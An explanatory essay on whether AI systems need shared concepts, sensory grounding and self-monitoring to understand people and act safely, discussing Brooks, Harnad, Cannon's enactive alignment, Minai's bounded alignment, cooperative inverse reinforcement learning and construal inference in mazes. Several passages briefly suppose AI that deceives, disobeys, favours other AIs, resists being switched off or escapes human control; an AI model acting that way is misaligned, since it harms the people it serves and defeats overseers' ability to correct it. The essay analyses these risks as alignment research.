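# Do AI systems need shared concepts, senses and self-monitoring to understand people and be safe around them?

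## What does the claim say, and what do its terms mean?

An artificial agent is a computer system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal. People usually state the goal in ordinary language or show it by example, and both leave a great deal unsaid. Researchers in robotics, cognitive science and AI safety have argued for different combinations of requirements that an agent must meet to fill those gaps correctly and be safe around people.

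Three requirements recur. The first is *shared concepts*, which means that the agent divides up a situation as people do and treats the same features as important. Two agents that do this have a shared frame of reference, so they mean the same things by their words and goals. The second is *sensory grounding*, a link through perception or action between a word or internal state and the thing it stands for. The third is a *self-monitoring loop*, in which the agent measures its state, compares the measurement with a target (the reference value) and acts to reduce the difference.

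Advocates expect different things from an agent that has shared concepts, senses and self-monitoring. It might *understand a goal*, meaning it can tell which results the person would accept. It might *communicate*, meaning it and the person are talking about the same thing. Or it might *act safely*, meaning it doesn't harm anyone or override what people want. One of these outcomes can easily occur without the others. A burglar understands that the owners want to keep their silver but takes it anyway, and a fence around a pond protects children without understanding anything. Three requirements and three outcomes make nine separate claims, and evidence for one may not affect the other eight.

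### The basic terms

A *language model* is a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, that learns from text. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how it learns. The model turns each word or piece of a word into a vector, a long list of numbers, and estimates how probable each possible next piece is. Training then adjusts the network to make the piece that actually came next more probable. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Such a vector is one kind of *representation*, an internal state that stands for something else.

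A *vision-language model* learns from images and text together, often from pictures with captions, so that it represents a photograph of a mug and the word "mug" as similar lists of numbers. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is an example. A *vision-language-action model* also outputs robot movements. PaLM-E, a robot model, is an early relative. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) describes it as starting from a language model's representations and enriching them with what the robot senses.

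A *concept* is a way of grouping things with some grasp of what matters about the group. A system can represent something without having the concept for it. For example, it can store every pixel of a photo of a breakfast table and have no grouping that matches "leftovers".

*Embodiment* means having a body, physical or simulated, through which an agent senses and acts. An agent can have a body and perceive very little. A factory robot that sprays paint may correct for the pull of gravity on its arm without sensing the shape of the part it is painting. An airline booking system has no body but receives thousands of requests a second from the outside world.

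*Reward* is a score that a training process assigns to a system's behaviour, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method for chatbots, people rank samples of the system's behaviour, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and its predictions become the reward. Rane and colleagues point out that this method acts on behaviour, and that nobody knows exactly how it affects the system's underlying concepts.

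### Where the claim comes from

Most of the vocabulary comes from two papers published in 1990. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks (1990) argued that AI had stalled because its programs manipulated symbols that had no connection to anything physical. His "physical grounding hypothesis" was that an intelligent system's representations must be grounded in the physical world through sensors and motors. He built robots with hardly any internal model because he held that "the world is its own best model", provided the robot senses it often enough. One of them, Allen, also had a self-monitoring loop. Its top layer of control chose a distant place to head for, but a lower layer kept steering the robot around obstacles, so the top layer tracked the distance and direction actually travelled and sent down corrections.

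In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a formal system could have their own meaning, rather than just the meaning their readers give them. He compared this to learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary alone.

Brooks's goal was intelligence, and Harnad's was meaning. Safety became a goal later, with Kaj Sotala. His paper *Concept learning for safe autonomous AI*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced for a 2015 workshop, proposed building systems that form their concepts by rules like those of the human brain. According to the project summary that Kumar (2016) published in *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala*, an AI system must understand human values in order to respect them, and it needs concepts similar to ours to understand them. Rane and colleagues likewise argued in 2024 that *concept alignment*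 has to come before *value alignment*. Concept alignment is agreement between a person and a machine on the concepts with which they describe a situation. Value alignment is agreement between what a machine pursues and what people want or judge right.

A recent version of the argument appears in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026), which says agreement on how to represent a situation should come before agreement on values, though it presents this as a practical order of work. It also grants that existing training methods work where agreement about the situation already exists.

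The self-monitoring requirement has a separate origin, in control engineering and in the physiologist Walter Cannon's work on how bodies keep temperature and blood sugar steady.

### Three things that go by the name of grounding

Brooks and Harnad use "grounding" to mean a connection between words and things that comes through the senses. The word "mug" connects to mugs because the agent has seen or handled some. People now use "grounding" far more widely, which causes much confusion.

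Researchers who study conversation use "grounding" differently, to mean the steps by which speakers check that they have understood each other ("the blue one?" "no, the one by the sink"). These steps build common ground, which *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026), following the psychologists Clark and Brennan, defines as the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two participants share and know that they share. If two people both know that the coffee is unfinished but neither knows that the other knows, that fact is not yet common ground, and one of them may still feel the need to ask.

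In commercial software, grounding a chatbot usually means giving it documents or a database to draw on in its answers. A kitchen robot that can look things up in the dishwasher manual is grounded in this sense, but this kind of grounding is irrelevant to the claim.

Chandu and colleagues (2021), in *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP*, observed that language-processing research mostly used "grounding" to mean linking concepts to a context such as a knowledge base or an image. They argued that the conversational sense of the word covers this and more. Bajaj, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding from an AI and Cognitive Science Lens*, illustrate the difference with a survey drone. The drone relies on stored knowledge of the area and the mission until it meets an object it cannot identify, and then it has to ask its human operator questions. Bajaj and colleagues also complain that without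 a settled definition, nobody can tell a real advance from an adjustment to one task. Coelho Mollo and Millière count as many as five meanings of the term.

According to *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2023), two parties need "shared perception of a shared world", as well as discussion and negotiation, to establish common ground. This seems too strong, since people can settle what they mean over the telephone. In any case, the claim needs its own evidence, because it does not follow from the definition of either term.

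### A robot that clears the table

Suppose a robot with a camera and one arm works in a kitchen. Someone at the table says, "Clear the table but leave what I'm still using." The table has an empty plate, a half-full mug of coffee, a newspaper and a bread knife on it.

"Still using" is a shared concept that no list of visible features captures. A mug that nobody has touched for ten minutes may still be in use, and a plate that the person has just touched to push it away is not. Sotala had larger concepts in mind, such as well-being and rights, but the difficulty is the same. In a comment under *My new paper*, his forum post about the 2015 workshop paper, he explained that nobody can write out criteria that settle every case of such a concept. Engineers might instead build a system that can learn it.

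The robot needs sensory grounding to apply the concept to this mug. A model trained only on text may produce the correct sentence that people dislike losing a half-full mug, but it cannot determine whether the mug on the table is half full unless somebody describes it. The model then relies on that person's sight to connect the concept to the mug.

The robot uses the self-monitoring loop once it starts work. If the reference value is "no finished items on the table", the robot counts the finished items, removes one and counts again. When the person picks the newspaper back up, the next count should change. But a loop can run without any understanding. Harnad mentions the thermostat, which behaves as if it followed a rule about 70 degrees although nothing inside it represents the rule. And if the reference value is "bare table", the robot can take the coffee even when the loop works flawlessly.

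Brooks's robot Herbert did a version of this job. It wandered around offices and took soda cans from people's desks. A laser-based finder lined the robot up with a can-shaped object, the arm started to move once wheel sensors showed that the body had stopped, and the hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. If a person handed Herbert a can, the arm would carry that off too. Herbert had plenty of sensory grounding and feedback, but none of the behaviours Brooks lists, which are obstacle avoidance, wall following, can recognition and 15 arm behaviours, checks whether the person at the desk has finished drinking.

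Here are the nine claims as they apply to the kitchen.

| | Understanding the goal | Communicating | Acting safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared concepts** | The robot sorts objects into "in use" and "finished" as the person would | "Are you done with this?" means the same to both | The robot treats a bread knife as a hazard as well as clutter |
| **Sensory grounding** | The robot can tell that this mug still has coffee in it | "That one", with a pointing finger, picks out the same mug for both | The robot detects that the coffee is hot before it tilts the mug |
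| **Self-monitoring loop** | The robot updates its list when the person picks up the newspaper | The robot checks whether its question got an answer that fits, and asks again if not | The robot measures its speed and grip, and stops when a hand comes near |

### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

The strength of the claim that an agent "needs" one of these things depends on which logical relation is meant. In the definitions below, R is a requirement and O is an outcome. R is *necessary* for O if no agent achieves O without R, so that P(O | not R) = 0. R is *sufficient* for O if every agent with R achieves O, so that P(O | R) = 1. R merely *helps* if it raises the chance of O while everything else stays the same, so that P(O | R) > P(O | not R).

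A single agent that achieves O without R disproves the claim that R is necessary for O, and a single agent that has R but fails at O disproves the claim that R is sufficient. Testing whether R helps requires comparing agents that differ in R and in as little else as possible, because single cases can't settle it. The claim that R helps is false if agents with R do no better at O.

Counterexamples need careful interpretation, though. A kitchen robot might follow one crude rule, which is to remove everything except what lies within arm's length of a seated person. It has no concept of use, yet on most mornings it leaves the person's coffee alone. This may well be evidence that safe action in this kitchen doesn't require shared concepts. It doesn't show that the robot understands people without them, because the robot fails to clear an empty plate that the person has pushed aside but kept within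 reach. Success is good evidence of understanding only if it continues when the situation changes in ways like this.

Someone who believes that AI systems need shared concepts can explain any success by saying that the system must have had the concept. If passing the test is the only evidence of the concept, the claim is true by definition and nobody learns anything from it. Researchers therefore have to measure the requirement separately from the outcome. For instance, they can first compare how a model and people judge the similarity of the same objects, and then look at how the model behaves.

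Published statements differ a good deal in strength. Brooks wrote "necessary", but accepted that evidence would have to decide. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to him, calls robotics neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research and proposes software environments, such as operating systems, as a complement to robots. The two positions are closer than they seem if an operating system counts as a world that an agent can sense and act in, but Brooks specified a physical world. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that embodiment and training on several kinds of input are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's internal states to refer to things in the world. They leave open whether such a model understands anything, so their conclusion alone cannot settle any of the nine claims.

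Both of Sotala's steps are necessity claims. An agent that had excellent human-like concepts and still behaved badly would not refute them, though it would refute the idea that having the right concepts is enough for safety. Rane and colleagues make a necessity claim about values. They also come close to a sufficiency claim about communication, since they expect concept alignment to let people converse with machines as well as they do with each other.

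Calling something necessary also doesn't specify how much of it an agent needs. Rane and colleagues note that two people can talk about apples without trouble even if one thinks of a sweet red apple and the other of a tart green one. Something necessary may still be easy to get. Sotala (2015), in *Concept Safety*, considered the possibility that a given task and body of data have one best organisation, which brains and machines would both tend to find. They would then come to share concepts with little or no extra effort. He added that this assumes the same organisation is best for living cells and for digital computers, which he doubted was literally true. It also assumes that human brains have evolved to come close to that organisation, which he thought more likely for old skills, such as combining sight and touch, than for recent ones, such as abstract mathematics.

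## Would an AI built to be more like a human share human values?

Sotala proposed copying the rules by which the human brain forms concepts. Some researchers would go further and give a machine something like a human body, human needs and a human upbringing. They argue that it would then notice and care about the same things people do, without anyone having to write those things down.

Michael Cannon's *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* states this idea as numbered premises, which makes it easier to check than most versions. Cannon starts with the familiar worry that a powerful AI asked to solve climate change might get rid of humans, which would solve the problem as stated. He argues that this would happen because the AI treats different things as relevant than people do, so he restates the alignment problem as how to make what is relevant to humans relevant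 to AI.

Cannon thinks most researchers try to fix this by giving the machine a better objective. He includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who proposes that a machine should start out unsure what people want and learn it from their choices. In Cannon's view, this still gives the machine an objective, but at a higher level. He traces the approach to a definition of intelligence as skill at solving problems, which assumes that somebody has already decided what the problem is.

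### What matters to a living thing

Cannon's alternative comes from enactivism, a school of cognitive science that explains minds by starting from what living things must do to stay alive. A cell makes its own parts and exchanges matter with its surroundings through its membrane. It has to keep some substances and get rid of others, or it dies. Sugar and poison therefore matter to the cell because of what it is. In what enactivists call *sense-making*, an organism picks out the differences, in itself and around it, that affect its survival. Machines also exchange matter and energy with their surroundings, but for Cannon the significant difference is that people maintain machines from outside.

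He connects sense-making with the *frame problem*, an old difficulty in AI, which he takes broadly to mean the problem of specifying what is relevant in a given situation. When the kitchen robot lifts a mug, for example, the coffee moves with it, the walls stay the same colour, and the person may have been about to drink. The robot can't check every fact that might matter, because there is no end to them, and a rule about which ones to ignore would need further rules about when to apply it.

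An organism has an answer before it starts, according to Cannon, because its needs and its body already settle what shows up as mattering. He calls the result the organism's frame of reference. If the same things settle it for two beings, they have a shared frame of reference. The argument then goes like this:

1. What an entity values is a function of what is relevant to it.
2. What is relevant to it is a function of the kind of being it is.
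3. So what an entity values is a function of the kind of being it is.
4. Beings of similar kinds will have shared values.
5. So if AI and humans are similar kinds of beings, they will have shared values.

Cannon's first list of the similarities that matter has four features, taken from enactivist writing. The AI would have a body with a particular location. It would be embedded in physical and social surroundings, and its mind would extend into tools, as a person's does into a phone. It would also be "enactive", meaning a precarious living system that has to keep itself going.

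Cannon calls this "high bandwidth" alignment because the AI's values come from within, from the kind of thing it is. In "low bandwidth" alignment, the AI reasons as people do but remains a machine, and its values come from outside. He places existing methods at the low-bandwidth end. He considers the two approaches compatible but admits that the high-bandwidth end is much harder to reach.

He also concedes that similarity guarantees nothing. Humans are very similar to one another, yet they have built nuclear weapons that threaten them all. He hopes for an aligned "problem-space", in which people and machines at least agree on what the problem is, even if they solve it differently.

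### The step from similar beings to shared values

The conclusion about AI and humans applies premise 4 to one case, so it would follow from that premise even if steps 1 to 3 were false. Presumably Cannon means those steps to support premise 4, so the question is how much they support it.

Step 3 says that a being's values are a function of the kind of being it is. This implies that two beings of exactly the same kind have the same values, but not that beings of similar kinds have similar values. A small difference in kind might produce a large difference in values, and nothing in enactivism rules that out.

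*How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* (Dietrich, Fields and colleagues, 2024) cites research on how widely humans vary in memory, imagery and personality, and in where they fall between empathy and sociopathy. So either "human" is too broad a kind to determine anyone's values, or values also depend on things like upbringing, which K leaves out. Engineers would have to match a particular person in the first case, and do more than build the right kind of being in the second.

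It also doesn't follow that an AI unlike humans would have different values. Even if values depend entirely on the kind of being, different kinds may have the same values, just as 2 and −2 have the same square. This matters because the claim under test is often that an AI *needs* to be human-like. Cannon writes that we must make what is relevant to humans relevant to AI, and proposes doing so by making AI similar to humans, but his premises don't rule out other ways.

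This leaves the weaker claim that similarity helps, which could well be true. But Cannon reports no comparison of more and less human-like agents, and he could not have tested anything close to a machine that maintains itself as a cell does.

### Models of each other's minds

Ali Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, also wants AI to be more like an animal, but for a different reason. He thinks perfect alignment is impossible for any machine with general intelligence, and proposes *bounded alignment* instead. An agent is boundedly aligned if its behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, even when it isn't the best option. People expect roughly the same of well-behaved humans and trained animals.

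Minai's argument relies on *affordances*, the possibilities for perception and action that an agent's surroundings offer it. For example, an adult can chop onions on a kitchen worktop, and a cat can sleep there. Agents with very different bodies have very different affordances, so Minai thinks they will typically lack a common way of representing the world in which they could agree on values.

Minai cites the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued in 1974 that a human cannot imagine what it is like for a bat to be a bat. Even so, people can make some sense of animals. They can understand why a bee stings someone who swats at it, because people fight back too. Minai expects an advanced AI to be far harder to understand than a bat, because it might have unfamiliar sensors, have no kin, not age on an animal's timescale and be able to copy its own mind.

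His first recommendation is that designers give people and machines adequate *theories of mind* for each other, or working models of what the other perceives, believes and wants. He expects these to make communication easier and the agent more tolerant of correction. Building AI with animal-like architecture and drives is, he says, an obvious way to do this, though there may be others. He would also teach values in stages from the beginning, as people do with children. He compares the usual practice of training a powerful model first and correcting its behaviour afterwards to civilising an adult raised by wolves.

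Dietrich and colleagues discuss the same bat and draw a more relaxed conclusion about how much likeness a workable theory of mind requires. They argue that, in practice, understanding another creature's point of view means understanding what it can perceive, do, remember and care about. A biologist can know that a bat hunts by echo, and predict where it will fly, without knowing how echolocation feels. Minai can answer that decades of research have given only limited insight into rats, which are much closer to us than an AI would be. That is a good reason to think likeness would save a lot of work, but it doesn't show that likeness is required.

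Minai's own standard also counts against a strict requirement that AI be humanlike. Dogs rely largely on smell and have no hands, yet people routinely train them to an acceptable standard. Minai would say that dogs share our basic biology and many of our drives. Even if those similarities are necessary, they fall far short of being humanlike.

Bennett and Maruyama (2021) set a stricter requirement in *Philosophical Specification of Empathetic Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. They want an agent that can work out what people intend, including rules that nobody has stated. They begin with all the pairs that match a situation with an ethical response to it. An agent that only memorises such pairs won't know how to respond to a situation missing from its list. It needs a concept that is true of every ethical pair and no others, and it has to learn that concept from the limited examples people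 can give.

Their method is to choose the weakest rule that is both necessary and sufficient for the examples, meaning the one that asserts as little as possible while still fitting them all. Suppose people approve when the kitchen robot removes an empty plate, and object when it removes a half-full mug or a newspaper that someone is reading. A rule that names those three objects and a rule about whether anyone is still using the object both fit every example, but only the second also covers a bowl of soup.

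The agent uses what Bennett and Maruyama call mirror symbols to understand *why* people object. The same symbol stands for an experience whether the agent has it or sees someone else have it. They based the idea on mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when someone performs an action and when they see another person perform it. If the agent sees a person suffering, the symbol calls up the agent's own past suffering, and the agent infers that the person wants the suffering to stop.

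Bennett and Maruyama say that agents can empathize with each other, or correctly read each other's intent, only if they have "similar compulsions" and comparable past experience. They assume that engineers can give an AI agent objective functions (scores it tries to improve) that approximate human pain, pleasure and hunger.

Bennett and Maruyama later loosen the requirement that an agent have human-like feelings. An agent without them could still learn from watching how people react, provided the reactions had some bearing on its own objectives. It could then infer "something" of what people are going through and use this to make its objectives more human-like. So human-like feelings seem to help, perhaps a lot, but by this account they aren't strictly required. A vet can tell that a dog's tail hurts without ever having had a tail. Neither version has been tested, since Bennett and Maruyama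 give a specification and report no working agent. They also say that the right objective functions would be very difficult to construct.

### One loaf, two hungry people

Suppose the likeness works perfectly and the machine ends up with values just like ours. That might still be bad news.

Ann and Ben are hungry and have one loaf between them. Each cares only about their own share, so if Ann gets a share x, her utility is x and Ben's is 1 − x. Both would say they want "bread for me", so in one sense their values are the same, but whatever one gains, the other loses. Suppose there is also a robot that doesn't eat and whose only aim is for Ann to eat, so its utility is also x. The robot is much less like Ann than Ben is, but it ranks every division of the loaf exactly as she does.

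"Shared values" can therefore mean that two agents have similar values, as Ann and Ben do, or that their values favour the same people, as Ann's and the robot's do. People who want safe AI mostly need the second. Cannon's account of where values come from points to the first, because it derives what matters to an organism from its *own* survival. If engineers built a machine that depended on energy and repair as people depend on food, it would understand very well why people want those things, but it would also have a reason to compete with people for them.

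*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a version of this in inverse reinforcement learning, an engineering method that infers what someone wants from what they do. A robot that watches a person in the morning can learn that the person wants coffee, but if it adopts that want as its own, it will want coffee for itself. The paper instead gives the robot one fixed objective, to increase the person's reward, and the robot has to find out what that reward is.

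"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" defines the problem of aligning a robot with a human's values as a game in which both players receive the same payoff but only the human knows the reward. In one example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that the robot doesn't know. The human goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. These are worth 90θ, 90(1 − θ) and 50, so the robot should make only paperclips if its estimate of θ is above 5/9, only staples if it is below 4/9, and 50 of each in between.

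Suppose θ, the value of a paperclip to the human, is 0.52, and a staple is worth 0.48 to her. The robot starts out thinking every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If she acts as though the robot weren't there, she makes two paperclips, because she slightly prefers them. If the robot assumes she is acting only for herself, it then estimates θ at 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one paperclip and one staple, and the robot understands this as a signal that she has no strong preference, it makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that demonstrating a task as if alone is not always the best way to teach it.

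This is a small example of Minai's pair of mutual models. The human anticipates how the robot will interpret her, and the robot anticipates why she would act that way. Yet the robot has different powers from hers and no use of its own for stationery. The example shows that the idea of an agent that serves human values without being like a human is coherent. It doesn't show how to build one, because the robot's payoff is defined as the human's and both players are assumed to describe the situation in the same terms.

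Humans feed their children and help strangers, so a thoroughly human-like AI would probably have caring motives as well as selfish ones. Some researchers hope that a machine with its own needs and vulnerabilities would come to care about others. But people often help their own group first, and an AI with human-like loyalties might well count other AIs as its group. Minai's list of animal drives also includes dominance-seeking, and he places self-preservation at the root of the rest.

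### Knowing what someone wants

Even a perfect understanding of people doesn't determine what an agent will do with it. The standard statement of this point is the *orthogonality thesis* from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which holds that, with a few exceptions, how intelligent an agent is places no limit in principle on what it ultimately wants. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A highly intelligent machine could, for example, have the sole goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

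Bostrom draws on David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, but the thesis doesn't depend on that view. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire might override them, or a very intelligent system might never form them. Bostrom also allows for exceptions. A very simple system might have no room for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

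Applied to human-like AI, the thesis implies that understanding people and acting ethically are separate, whereas Minai, like Bennett and Maruyama, hopes to get both together. A con artist can have a good theory of mind and still cheat people. Similarly, Bennett and Maruyama's agent can know the concept c, and be able to say which responses people consider ethical, without acting on it. In their specification, the agent behaves ethically because it treats c as part of every goal, which the designers have to arrange separately. The agent also learns c from the people around it, and Bennett and Maruyama warn that an agent that started out among criminals might learn the wrong thing.

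A sufficiently intelligent machine might work out what its makers really meant, but it will adopt that as its goal only if its existing goals lead it to. Its makers have to build in goals that do this while the system is still too simple to understand them. Whether present-day systems act on what they understand about people is a question for experiments.

Enactivists could reply that, for a living thing, noticing that something is relevant already involves having a stake in it. The organism doesn't first register neutral facts and then decide whether to care. On this view, a machine with no stakes wouldn't properly understand harm. This may be right about organisms, but it leaves open whose welfare the stake concerns. A fox, for example, is acutely sensitive to what a hen is about to do because it wants to eat the hen.

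Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, criticize the use of the orthogonality thesis to argue that AI threatens human existence. That argument also assumes that superintelligent AI would escape human control. Müller and Cannon argue that this assumption requires *general* intelligence, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about *instrumental* intelligence, the skill of reaching a given goal. They conclude that the argument is invalid because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. Their objection has some force against the argument they reconstruct, but it gives little support to the proposal to build human-like AI, because a machine that could question its own goals might revise them in any direction.

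Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about what is possible and doesn't establish what is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for moving from the possibility of an AI with hostile goals to the conclusion that one is likely. Bostrom himself writes that a digital mind copied in fine detail from a human brain might inherit that person's motives, although the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. So a close enough copy might be more predictable than a machine designed from scratch. An AI with a broadly human body, surroundings and needs would resemble a person much less closely than such a copy.

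Avoiding human-like drives doesn't remove the danger of competition either. Bostrom argues that agents with a wide range of goals would want to survive, because an agent that no longer exists can't usually pursue its goal. But an agent that values survival only as a means can give it up. The robot that only wants Ann to eat has no reason to resist being switched off if that would get Ann more bread, while a being that values its life for its own sake does have a reason to resist.

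### What a human-like AI would cost

Cannon acknowledges a drawback of his own proposal. Much of AI's appeal is that it is a tireless machine and can find solutions people would miss, and it loses more of that advantage the more it resembles a human. He adds that this trade-off may apply only to the enactive approach, and that it at least forces people to ask what they want AI for.

Minai also describes a trade-off, in which making AI more like us in some respects makes it more useful but less obedient. A useful agent, such as a robot waiter or a nursing-home attendant, needs autonomy, self-motivation, creativity and lifelong learning, all of which animals have. Those attributes also allow it to deceive, disobey and do harm. This seems to be the reverse of Cannon's trade-off, in which making AI more like us makes it less useful but better aligned.

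Cannon and Minai disagree less than they seem to, because Cannon is thinking of human limits such as tiredness, and Minai of human drives and independence. But engineers could easily copy one without the other, which is most worrying in copycat versions of the proposal. An AI with human ambition that never sleeps and can duplicate itself would lack much of what keeps ambitious humans in check.

Minai expects such machines to have far more memory and processing power than people, and to be able to modify their own minds quickly.

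Dietrich and colleagues object to giving machines a human psychology, largely out of concern for the machines. A machine with a psychology like ours could probably suffer and fear death, and a company that built one to do unwanted work would in effect be building a slave. They leave open whether AI can be conscious, but think the possibility alone creates a moral risk. They also doubt that humans are a good model. People have failed for generations to solve problems such as living together peacefully, and a faithful copy would presumably share those failings.

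In their view, AI is most useful where it differs from us. Autopilots pay attention better than most pilots do, and AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, outperforms teams of human scientists. They want AI to resemble us only in being a good team player, which takes a theory of mind, some capacity to care about other people's goals, and the sense to ask for help when it can't solve a problem alone. Even if it has never felt thirst, a kitchen robot with these abilities could ask "Are you done with this?" and leave the mug where it is.

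## What goes wrong when a machine and a person use different concepts?

A machine can serve a person without being like one, but it has to find out what the person wants. One way is to infer this from what people do. The inference goes wrong if the machine misunderstands how the person sees the situation, and more observation can make the mistake worse.

### Working backwards from actions to wants

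In the usual version of inverse reinforcement learning, the machine goes through five steps to get from someone's behaviour to a reward that would explain it:

1. It takes a model of the situation, which lists the actions open to the person and where each one leads.
2. It takes a set of guesses about what the person wants and gives each guess a starting probability, or prior.
3. For each guess, it works out how valuable each action would be to someone with those wants.
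4. It turns these values into predictions by assuming that people choose an action with probability proportional to exp(β × its value).
5. It compares the predictions with what the person did. Guesses that made the action likely gain probability, and the others lose it.

The number β measures how reliably people pick the better option. At β = 0, they choose at random. At β = 1, they are about 2.7 times as likely to pick an option as one worth a point less, and at β = 3, about 20 times as likely. Using this rule means assuming that people sometimes make mistakes, but make large ones less often than small ones.

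Each guess in step 2 usually gives weights to a set of *features*, which are measurable properties that engineers choose, such as the distance between a robot's hand and a laptop. Once the machine has learned the weights, it can apply them somewhere new. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a machine that works out at home that someone dislikes spinach and can then predict what they will avoid in a restaurant.

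### What the person thinks the options are

Step 1 assumes that the person and the machine have the same model of the situation. Rane and colleagues argue that this is often false, because people simplify. Someone planning a walk across town doesn't keep every door and kerb in mind. Rane and colleagues call this simplified model a *construal*, and it contains only some of the concepts the person could have used. For example, the construal of someone standing in a bike lane may leave out the bike lane. A machine that assumes the person has the lane in mind might infer that they want a bicycle to hit them.

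The proposed remedy is to infer the reward and the construal together. Let R be the reward, T̃ the person's construal of where actions lead, and ζ the behaviour. The machine then computes the joint posterior, meaning the probability of each combination after seeing the behaviour:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

The standard method works out only P(R | ζ), and it does so as if T̃ were the true model.

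A small example shows how much this can matter. A woman can reach the lift by a corridor in 6 steps or through a side room in 3. She loses 1 point per step, and she takes the corridor. The machine assigns equal prior probability to two hypotheses. Either she is indifferent to the room, or she dislikes it and loses an extra 5 points by going through it. In this example, β = 1.

If she knows about the door to the room, the short route is worth −3 to her when she is indifferent and −8 when she dislikes the room. The corridor is worth −6 either way. Her chances of taking the corridor are:

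- indifferent: e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻³) = 0.047
- dislikes the room: e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸) = 0.881

The machine therefore puts dislike at 0.881 / (0.881 + 0.047), or 95%.

But if she doesn't know about the door, she takes the corridor whatever she thinks of the room. A machine that assigns a 50% chance that she doesn't know has four cases to consider, each with a prior of 25%.

| Case | Chance that she takes the corridor | Probability after she does |
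|---|---|---|
| Indifferent, knows of the door | 0.047 | 2% |
| Indifferent, doesn't know | 1 | 34% |
| Dislikes the room, knows of the door | 0.881 | 30% |
| Dislikes the room, doesn't know | 1 | 34% |

The two "dislikes" rows add up to 64%, which is only a little above the 50% the machine started with.

If she takes the corridor every day, the first machine is 99.7% confident after two days that she dislikes the room, and almost certain after ten. The second machine's confidence falls to 56% after ten days, because someone who knew of the door would probably have used it at least once by then, even if she disliked the room. If the first machine controls the building, it might keep the door locked for her sake.

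Rane and colleagues also give a ceiling on how much worse a machine can do on the real task by ignoring construals: γ × Rmax / (1 − γ)² × D. Here γ sets how much later rewards count, Rmax is the largest reward for a single step, and D is the largest mismatch between what an action does and what the person expects it to do. The ceiling rises quickly as γ approaches 1. The part before D is 90 times Rmax at γ = 0.9 and 9,900 times Rmax at γ = 0.99. A high ceiling allows for large losses but doesn't show that they happen. For a door the person hasn't noticed, D takes its highest value, 2, so the ceiling at γ = 0.9 is 180 Rmax, even though the total rewards from two ways of acting can never differ by more than 20 Rmax.

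### The mazes

Rane and colleagues therefore looked for the effect in three small mazes. Each has a start, a pink goal, a yellow goal and some blue blocks. Simulated walkers can cross the blocks only at notches, which are squares in a slightly lighter blue. The walkers differ in whether they notice notches and in which goal they prefer, which gives four scenarios. Each walker crosses all three mazes.

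In the difficult scenario, a walker prefers pink but doesn't notice the notches. She can reach the pink goal without them in only one of the three mazes, so she goes to yellow in the other two. The standard method confidently infers that she prefers yellow, while the joint method correctly infers that she prefers pink.

Next, 100 people watched replays of the same walks. They answered true or false on whether the walker realised she could pass through notches and whether she preferred pink. In the difficult scenario, 70% got her preference right, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. People's answers about preferences correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and 0.76 with the standard method's.

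Those correlations rest on only four scenarios each, so they are weak evidence on their own. The instructions also told participants that walkers might not be paying attention to the notches, and that everyone heads for their preferred colour if they think they can get there. So the participants, like the joint method, were given the crucial hypothesis. The experiment shows that people can use it, but not that they would have come up with it themselves. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that a hard-coded set of construals like theirs would be clearly insufficient in the real world, which has countless more features.

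The results also don't quite support the word "prerequisite", because the standard method can infer the right values without inferring the right concepts. When a walker misses the notches and really does prefer yellow, the method gets her preference right despite being wrong about her construal. This is luck, and a new maze could easily reveal the error.

More importantly, the joint method never shared the walker's construal. Its own model included the notches, and it allowed for the possibility that hers didn't. An adult can do the same with a child. Rane and colleagues (2024) point out that young children think a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour equal amounts. They suggest that this could make it hard to agree on a fair division. But an adult who knows how the child thinks can use identical glasses. It seems that the machine needs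 an accurate model of the person's concepts but can have different ones of its own.

### Gavagai

Missing a notch is a mild case, since the walker presumably knows what a gap is. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine described a much harder one. A linguist learning an unknown language sees a native speaker point towards a rabbit in the grass and say "gavagai". The obvious translation is "rabbit", but the word could also mean "undetached rabbit part" or "rabbit stage", a brief slice of a rabbit's life. Seeing more rabbits won't settle which meaning is right, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts.

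Rane and colleagues use this to argue that fluent language doesn't prove shared concepts. The problem applies to behaviour too. Someone who steps carefully around a rabbit also steps around undetached rabbit parts, so we can't tell from watching her which concept she has in mind. In inverse reinforcement learning terms, several sets of features predict the same actions.

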